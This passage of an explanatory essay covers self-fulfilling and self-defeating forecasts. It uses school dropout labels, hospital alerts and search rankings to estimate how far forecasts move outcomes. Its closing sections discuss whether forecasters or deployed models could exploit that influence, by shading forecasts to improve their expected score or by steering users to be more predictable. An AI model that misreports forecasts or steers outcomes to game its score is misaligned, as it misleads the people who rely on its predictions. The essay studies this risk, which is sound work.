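Students who score just below 0.755 get the high-risk label, and those just above it get the moderate-risk label. A *regression discontinuity* design estimates the label's effect from the jump in the graduation rate at this cut-off, where the students are otherwise nearly the same. Using 1,888 students close to the cut-off, Perdomo and colleagues estimated that the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). At the cut-off between low and moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). An effect of 4.8 points would be large, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th, but the data are also consistent with no effect.

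We can express this result as a slope if we treat each label as a forecast equal to the graduation rate of the students who received it. Changing a label from moderate to high risk then lowers the forecast from 83% to about 70% and raises the chance of graduating by 4.8 points, which gives a slope of about −0.37. For a student whose self-consistent forecast is 80%, the linear model gives a best-scoring forecast of 74%, which would result in an 82% chance of graduating. Across the confidence interval, the best-scoring forecast could be as low as 70% or as high as 87%, so the study doesn't show whether a forecaster would score better by understating the chance or by overstating it.

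The straight line is also a simplification. Schools respond to the label, so the response to the score is flat except for jumps at the two cut-offs. If the point estimates are right, some students have no self-consistent score. For example, a student might have an 80% chance of graduating under a low-risk label, which requires a score above 0.815. A moderate-risk label, for scores from 0.755 to 0.815, would raise the chance to about 82%, and a high-risk label to about 87%. As with the government's rule for social distancing, no score equals the chance it produces, although a score of 0.81 is only about one percentage point below it.

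The uncertain effect may partly reflect how schools used the system. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state ran it from 2012 to 2023 without telling schools how to respond to a score or systematically recording what they did. Perdomo and colleagues also describe a randomised trial of early warning systems in 73 schools with about 38,000 students. After a year, chronic absence was slightly less common in the schools with a warning system, but suspensions and low grades had not changed.

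### Alerts in hospitals

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) applied the same design at Stanford Hospital. Every 15 minutes, a model scores each patient's risk of needing an emergency team, moving to intensive care, suffering cardiac arrest or dying. When the score reaches 65, the patient's nurse and physician receive an alert and meet to go through a checklist.

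Among 963 patients whose highest score was within 7 points of 65, the alert lowered the chance of the first three events by 10.4 percentage points (0.8 to 20.1). For all four events, the outcome the model predicts, the estimated reduction was 7.0 points, with an interval from a 16.6-point reduction to a 2.6-point increase. The researchers found no jump at 65 among patients whose clinicians never saw the scores, which makes it more likely that the alert caused the reduction. However, the result for the first three events was no longer statistically significant when they included patients further from the cut-off. They measured the effect of the whole package, including the meeting and the checklist.

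The slope depends heavily on how one converts alerts to probabilities. In the hospital's earlier tests, about one alert in five was correct, so one could treat an alert as raising the forecast from 0 to 20%. A 7-point reduction then implies a slope of −0.35. If an alert instead raises the forecast from 0 to 100%, the slope is only −0.07. For a patient whose self-consistent forecast is 20%, the best-scoring forecast is 26% with the first slope and 22% with the second.

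A randomised trial gives stronger evidence that such warnings work. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), a model analysed the heart tracings of 15,965 patients of 39 physicians. Patients were randomly assigned to two groups, and in one group the model warned the physician's team when a patient had a high risk of death. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, 3.6% of patients in the group with warnings died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the others. Among patients with high-risk tracings, the warnings cut the rate of death by 31% (10% to 47%). A patient with a 10% chance of dying without a warning would have about a 7% chance with one, so a forecast of 10% that was correct in silent testing would look about three points too high in use. The trial doesn't give a slope, because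 that requires comparing one forecast with another, and the trial compared warnings with no warnings.

In all these medical examples, the forecast prompted extra care, so the effect was self-defeating. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast forecasts of hospital readmission, which prompt follow-up care, with forecasts of death, which may lead doctors to withdraw treatment. A trial that gave doctors random forecasts of death would be unethical, so the most harmful self-fulfilling effects in medicine may also be the hardest to measure.

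### The order of search results

A search engine that puts a result at the top is in effect predicting that the user will want it. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt measured how much the position itself affects clicks. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results before the page appeared. From September 2023 to January 2024 they collected 45,625 usable clicks, almost all on Google. Google's top result got 43% of clicks in its usual place, 24% when the extension swapped it with the second result, and about 16% when it swapped it with the third.

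These numbers can be used to separate the ranking's foresight from its influence. Moving the runner-up down one place lowered its clicks by 6 percentage points, or 39%, so it normally gets about 15%. The top result's usual lead is therefore about 28 points. When the top result is in the runner-up's place, it still gets 24%, 9 points more than the runner-up does there. About a third of the lead comes from the result itself and two thirds from its position.

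In every order the researchers tried, the top result got the most clicks on average. They describe these rankings as close to performatively stable. A company that checked its ranking only against its own click records would conclude that the ranking was right, even if it had put the second-best result first.

If each position is treated as a forecast of the click rate it usually brings, moving the top result from second place to first raises the forecast by 28 percentage points and the chance of a click by 19, a slope of about 0.68. Because the slope is above ½, the linear model puts the forecast with the lowest expected Brier loss at one end of the range, which for this result is zero. A search engine optimized only to predict clicks on this result would therefore bury it, cutting its click rate to about 14% and the expected Brier loss from 0.245 to 0.138.

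| Change in the forecast | Effect on the chance | Rough slope | Honest forecast | Best-scoring forecast | Chance it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduation, from 83% to 70% | +4.8 points | −0.37 | 80% | 74% | 82% |
| Deterioration in hospital, from 0 to 20% | −7.0 points | −0.35 | 20% | 26% | 18% |
| Click on a result, from 15% to 43% | +19 points | 0.68 | 43% | 0 | 14% |

The confidence intervals for graduation and deterioration both include zero. The click estimate is much better supported, and the European Commission found a similar effect for British users in its case against Google. However, the participants were people the researchers knew or contacted. The last row is also based on extending a line fitted to two positions down to a forecast of zero.

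Influence over clicks can be much weaker for other items on the page. Using an earlier study of search advertising, *Performative Power* (2022) calculates that showing an advertisement in the first slot instead of the second gets it 21% more clicks, but raises the chance of a click on each display by only about half a percentage point.

### How many forecasts an experiment needs

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning yes-or-no predictions at random before anyone deploys a model, then testing whether the outcomes differ between the two groups. If the event happens with chance α₀ after one prediction and α₁ after the other, and s is their sum, the number of cases needed in each group is

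N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2(α₀ − α₁)²).

The constant is the threshold for statistical significance at the 5% level. The formula puts the average result exactly at this threshold, so a study of size N would detect the effect only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time requires about twice as many cases.

The same formula works for two probability forecasts. Suppose an experimenter publishes forecasts 10 points apart for events with a chance of about 60%. A slope of 0.5 moves the chance by 5 points, and the formula gives about 720 cases per group. A slope of 0.1 requires about 18,000, and a slope of 0.01 about 1.8 million. But small slopes also leave little room for misreporting, except when a forecast slightly affects a great many events at once, as Emily's belief did with 200 children.

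Gower-Winter and Krempl found no dataset built to study how outcomes respond to predictions, so they adapted one from a fashion website that had placed its recommended items at random on the left, in the centre or on the right. Placement affected clicks in the men's section but not detectably in the women's. The effect in the men's section was so small that tests on samples of 100,000 detected it only about half the time.

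The effect of a forecast is even harder to measure in elections and epidemics, because everybody gets the same forecast and there is no comparison group. Researchers can show different forecasts to different people, but this measures only how individuals react to a forecast, not how they react to one another.

### Whether anyone exploits the effect

No field study appears to have tested whether forecasters or deployed models exploit their influence on outcomes. The studies above measured how forecasts affect people. A full test would also check whether the forecasts deviate from the resulting chances in the direction that improves their expected score, which means exaggerating when forecasts are self-fulfilling and hedging towards one half when they are self-defeating.

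Someone looking at the second half alone could easily mistake the errors in the Wisconsin scores for hedging. The scores consistently understate students' chances of graduating, as a forecaster with a self-defeating effect would whenever the chance is above one half. But white students with a score of about 0.35 graduated about 80% of the time. A forecaster who hedged would not go below one half, and a slope of −0.37 could justify a gap of at most about 14 points. Training also did not reward steering outcomes. The model for 2020–21, for example, was trained on students who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, whose outcomes it could no longer affect.

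Search engines have more to gain from steering, since their influence is stronger and they can observe clicks within seconds. Outsiders can measure that influence with a browser extension, but because Google keeps its ranking system secret, they can't see whether it compares possible rankings on the same set of clicks or on the clicks that each ranking produces. Only the second method would reward a ranking for making its users more predictable.
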